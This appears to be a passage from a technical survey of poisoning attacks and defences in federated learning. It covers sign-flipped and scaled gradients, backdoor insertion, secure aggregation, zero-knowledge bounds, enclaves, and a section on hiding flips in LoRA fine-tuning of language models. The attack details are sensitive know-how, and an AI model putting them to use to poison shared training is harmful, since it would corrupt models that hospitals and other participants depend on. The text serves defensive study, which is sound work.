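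In Parsa and colleagues' double attack, half the attackers flip their gradients in the second round, and the other half add random noise to the model's parameters in the fifth. The noise has a mean of −5 times the average parameter and a variance 1.5 times that of the parameters. On CIFAR-100 with q = 0.6 and 40% malicious clients, FedLAW reached 38.02% and FedAvg 23.64%. At q = 0.9, FedLAW fell to 20.39%, about the same as Bulyan with bucketing at 20.86%.

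The double attack starts early, usually before FedLAW's weights have settled. A client that behaved honestly for the first 20 rounds and then started flipping its gradients would be a harder test. The server might already have dropped some honest clients by then, and they would struggle to return because FedLAW's scores favour clients that already have weight. Parsa and colleagues' analysis of strategic attackers doesn't cover this case, because it assumes equal weights when the attack begins.

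Defences that keep records of clients can become less sensitive when attackers alternate between honest and flipped gradients. In the distance example, an attacker that flips every second round is about 1.22 from an honest client after 100 rounds, compared with 2.12 if it flips every round. Honest clients are 0.71 apart, so the attacker is still distinguishable, but less clearly. The attack also does less damage, since half its updates help the model. SignGuard keeps no record of individual clients, so neither honest updates nor attacks in earlier rounds affect how it screens a client.

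### How realistic these attackers are

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that many published attacks assume too much. An attacker that needs honest clients' updates has to wait for the slowest client, and may then miss the deadline for submitting its own update. Attackers also cannot count on the server to select them. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of four or more being selected in a given round. When Chen and colleagues tested poisoning attacks under more realistic conditions, the results became less stable and depended more on the dataset.

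These objections come from a study of federated learning on phones, which tested the attacks against FedAvg, and they apply mainly to that setting. A Little Is Enough can shift gradients only slightly from the mean there anyway, since z is only about 0.01 if 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious. In a federation of hospitals, all members usually take part in every round, so attackers don't have to wait to be selected. Attackers who control several hospitals can also estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own honest gradients, although the estimate will be poor if their data differ from the other members' data. Even a single client can understate its loss or shrink a flipped gradient without seeing another client's update.

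## What deployed systems allow a defender to see

The gradient-based defences above require the server to read each client's gradient vector, but some federated systems hide these vectors because a server that can read them may also be able to recover private training data. *MineGrad* (2026) shows how a server that supplies a tampered pretrained model can recover a client's training samples from the gradients the client sends back.

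### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes the original protocol, and *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) divides it into five rounds of communication:

1. Clients publish keys through the server, and each pair of clients derives a shared secret from them.
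2. Each client splits its own secrets into shares and gives one to every other client.
3. Each pair expands its shared secret into a long random vector, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update, the other subtracts it, and both send the results.
4. The clients check that they all have the same list of who is still taking part.
5. The remaining clients send the server the shares it needs to remove any leftover masks.

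Suppose three hospitals want to add the values 2, 1 and 3, and numbers wrap round to 0 after 99. The first and second hospitals share the mask 40, the first and third share 15, and the second and third share 30. In each pair, the first one named adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the hospitals send 57, 91 and 58. Each number looks random, but their sum, 206, wraps round to 6. If the third hospital flips its value to −3, it sends 52 and the sum becomes 0. The server cannot tell who caused this, or even that anything is wrong, because honest values of 2, 1 and −3 would give the same result.

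If a hospital drops out, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel, so the others help the server rebuild them. A dishonest server could exploit this by claiming that a hospital had dropped out and then unmasking its late update. Each hospital therefore also adds a personal mask. The server can obtain either a hospital's shared masks or its personal mask, but not both.

*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) reports that the protocol less than doubles the traffic and still works if a third of the devices drop out. The server's work is harder to limit. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), rebuilding masks takes up most of the running time, and that work grows with the square of the number of clients. *ACCESS-FL* (2024), which is designed for stable groups of clients, lets each client share masks with only two others, so 100 clients need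 100 pairs instead of 4,950.

A client can still send its loss unmasked alongside its masked update. The server could then use the reported losses to decide which clients to include in the sum, but it could not run Krum, SignGuard or FedLAW, which need individual gradients. Clients could report their own alignment, but an attacker would report the alignment of its unflipped gradient. Even reporting the loss carries a privacy risk, since *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) notes that evaluation results can reveal private information.

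Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms, nine of them from industry. Seven support secure aggregation, and three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan. IBM's platform and Flower offer both, but an operator would need extra cryptography to combine the two features.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to limit the size of masked updates. Each client commits to its update, which hides the values but prevents the client from changing them later. It then proves that either every entry or the norm of the whole vector is within a limit. The server rejects clients whose proofs fail.

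A plain flip passes both checks, but the proofs stop attackers from using a large flip scale. In one experiment by Lycklama and colleagues, a single attacker among 30 clients planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30. Limiting the length of updates prevented this.

For an update with 262,000 parameters, a length proof took the client 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a slower one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client's proof, and each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the unprotected size. Checking a random sample of entries reduced the client's time to 9 seconds on the fast machine. This shortcut works only for limits on individual entries and assumes that an attacker must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the entries.

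The table shows the time per round with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the two figures marked with an asterisk.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With length proofs | With sampled entry proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s* | 131 s |
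| Text from Shakespeare | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s* | 1,114 s |

The text model had the smallest relative overhead because training itself took most of the time.

### Proving more than length

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce any public check on a single update if the check can be written as additions and multiplications. Clients verify one another's proofs while holding only shares of the updates, and the system sums the updates that pass. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, training on MNIST took 2.4 seconds per iteration and reached the same accuracy as without an attack.

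Whether EIFFeL catches a flipped gradient depends on the check it uses. A limit on the update's length won't catch one, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest Zeno++, a successor to Zeno that compares each update's direction with one computed from the server's own data and should reject most flips. Rules like Krum don't fit this design because they compare clients with one another. The researchers also assume that honest updates pass the check, and they suggest that clients test their own updates first. A children's hospital whose honest update is unusual enough to fail would then have no reason to take part in that round. EIFFeL's method for recovering from false shares works only if fewer than about a third of clients are malicious.

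In *ByzSFL* (2025), the server publishes a reference gradient, and each client proves that it calculated its trust score correctly before sending an encrypted, weighted update. If gradients that point against the reference score zero, as in FLTrust, a flipped gradient gets no weight.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) instead has clients prove that their whole models are close to a reference model, which makes a flip harder to detect. If the model's parameters form a vector of length 100 and the update has length 1 at right angles to it, the honest and flipped models still have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The proof also covers distance, and detecting a flip would have to rely mostly on that.

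Other proofs concern performance. *ZKP-FedEval* lets a client prove that its loss is below a threshold, but that loss does not measure the update the client submits. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), the client commits to the model it submits and proves that model's accuracy on a given dataset. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) also has the client prove its model's performance, and the server uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint, to check that the client submits the same model. The last two methods could catch a flip that clearly lowers performance, but the hash check requires the server to receive each client's individual model.

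### Proving that the client did the training

A proof of correct computation would catch a plain flip. The client would commit to its data and prove that its vector came from running the agreed training program on those data and the current model. The proof would fail for a reversed vector because the program would not have produced it. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists verifying computation among the uses of zero-knowledge proofs.

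The attacker could still choose false data. Suppose a model decides whether an X-ray shows pneumonia and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. Swapping the label reverses the gradient for that example and makes it nine times as long, even though the client computes the gradient correctly. The swap also raises the loss from 0.105 to 2.3. If the proof also covered the loss, the server could trust the reported loss, which would reflect the attack.

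Such proofs would take a lot of computation. When Lycklama and colleagues used a general-purpose proof system to limit the entries of a vector with only 8,192 parameters, the client needed between 208 and 610 seconds, depending on the encryption. Their specialised method took 5.5 seconds. Training involves several multiplications per parameter for every example, and a client that makes 20 passes over 600 examples repeats them 12,000 times. Proving all these multiplications would probably take far longer than training.

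Trusted hardware could avoid much of that work. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. If each client trained inside an enclave that signed the result, reversing the update afterwards would invalidate the signature. The client could still give the enclave false data.

*Papaya* (2021) uses an enclave for privacy instead. The enclave adds up the masks while the untrusted server adds up the masked updates, so each client sends the enclave only a small, fixed amount of data. An enclave that received the unmasked updates could run Krum or FedLAW without revealing them to anyone. But in the earlier example with 200 clients, all 1.3 gigabytes of gradients would have to enter the enclave in each exchange.

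### Hospitals and phones

A limit on the length of client updates may be enough to protect training across phones, even though plain flips pass it. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and all clients have similar data, plain flips leave 99.98% of each training step. To stop training, the attackers would have to multiply their flipped updates by 9,999, which the limit prevents. In a federation of ten hospitals, one attacker within the same limit removes 20% of the step, and can do more damage if the hospitals' data differ.

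The 0.01% figure comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who argued for it in 2021 largely on the basis of cost. They price a phone at about $25, so controlling 0.01% of a billion phones would take $2.5 million in devices alone. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and could probably earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a much larger share of phones, but would then probably control the server as well.

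Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested much larger fractions of malicious clients. Even at 1%, existing defences kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, and limiting the length of client updates protected the model about as well as more complex rules did. These results support simple defences for phones, but they don't establish whether such defences are enough for hospitals.

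When clients stay in training for many rounds, the server has more ways to find an attacker, such as averaging each client's gradients over time. These clients are also more likely to complete FedLAW's second exchange. If one phone in ten drops out during each exchange, 19% fail to complete both. But Parsa and colleagues' method requires the server to see individual gradients, and hospital data are especially sensitive. Hospitals would have to trust the server with their gradients or accept the overhead of some of the cryptography above.

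Lycklama and colleagues expect a server to detect untargeted attacks eventually because the model's accuracy stops improving. Detection is more likely if accuracy collapses than if it drops only slightly, as in the cases described earlier. With secure aggregation, though, the operator could not tell even from a collapse which client was responsible.

### A test under deployment conditions

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests under realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients that differed in their data, computing power and connections, and made 1% to 10% of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random each round and used FedAvg without any defence. The six datasets covered images, text and tables, and training lasted 500 to 2,000 rounds.

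Their software includes attacks that flip gradient signs and attacks that reverse the finished update. But the paper reports results only for backdoor attacks and omits all untargeted ones, so it does not show how much damage flipped gradients do in practice. Several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but not under realistic ones. On a dataset of shopping records, one backdoor worked well at only one fraction of malicious clients, and the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same fraction.

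It is uncertain how far this applies to flipped gradients. Random selection makes the number of attackers vary between rounds without changing their average share. With 10% malicious clients, about a third of rounds contain no attacker, and attackers make up at least half of the selected clients in about one round in 1,500. If all clients had similar data, flipping gradients without scaling them would shrink the average step to 80% of its normal size.

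In Parsa and colleagues' experiments, the same share of attackers reduced FedAvg to chance when clients' data differed strongly. Neither experiment shows whether random selection would have prevented that collapse. The attacker fractions described as "realistic" also vary widely. Chen and colleagues used fractions 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for attackers who rewrite updates.

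### Fine-tuning language models

Federated fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to clients' private text. *Thermo-FL* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning on edge devices, describes sending a reversed and amplified update as the simplest attack by a malicious client. It also considers outsiders who alter honest updates in transit to the server. There is little evidence on how much damage plain flips do in this setting, and some recent work focuses on other attacks. *FedLNS* (2026), for example, addresses clients that change the words the model should learn to predict.

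Many systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product changes the model. A client can hide a flip by reversing the signs of both matrices, because their product stays the same. For example, if B and A are the single numbers 3 and 2, their product is 6, and so is the product of −3 and −2. A server that tested this client's adapter by itself would find nothing wrong. But if 40% of clients did this and the server averaged B and A separately, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.4. Their product is 0.24, which is 4% of the honest value, compared with the 20% that the slowdown formula predicts.

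*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds that traditional statistical defences fail with LoRA, but malicious and honest updates still form different patterns. It trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier relies on clients starting from the same random seed, transfers poorly between models and may become less reliable as training changes the updates.

*FedLNS* instead examines normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and compares each client's changes to these layers with those from earlier updates. Flipping the whole update would reverse these changes too, but an attacker could flip every layer except these. Both defences need to see individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

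*FedReason* (2026) has a language model set the clients' weights from summaries of their updates. The experiment did not include fine-tuning a language model. Three of ten clients flipped the signs of their updates, which kept FedAvg at chance. In both runs, FedReason removed all three from the first round onward and removed no honest clients.

The attackers' updates were so large that each of the seven honest clients' updates pointed against the average of the other clients' updates. If all clients had similar data, this would happen whenever the attackers multiplied their flipped gradients by more than 2. FedReason still identified the attackers, but flipped gradients that weren't scaled up would be harder to recognise.
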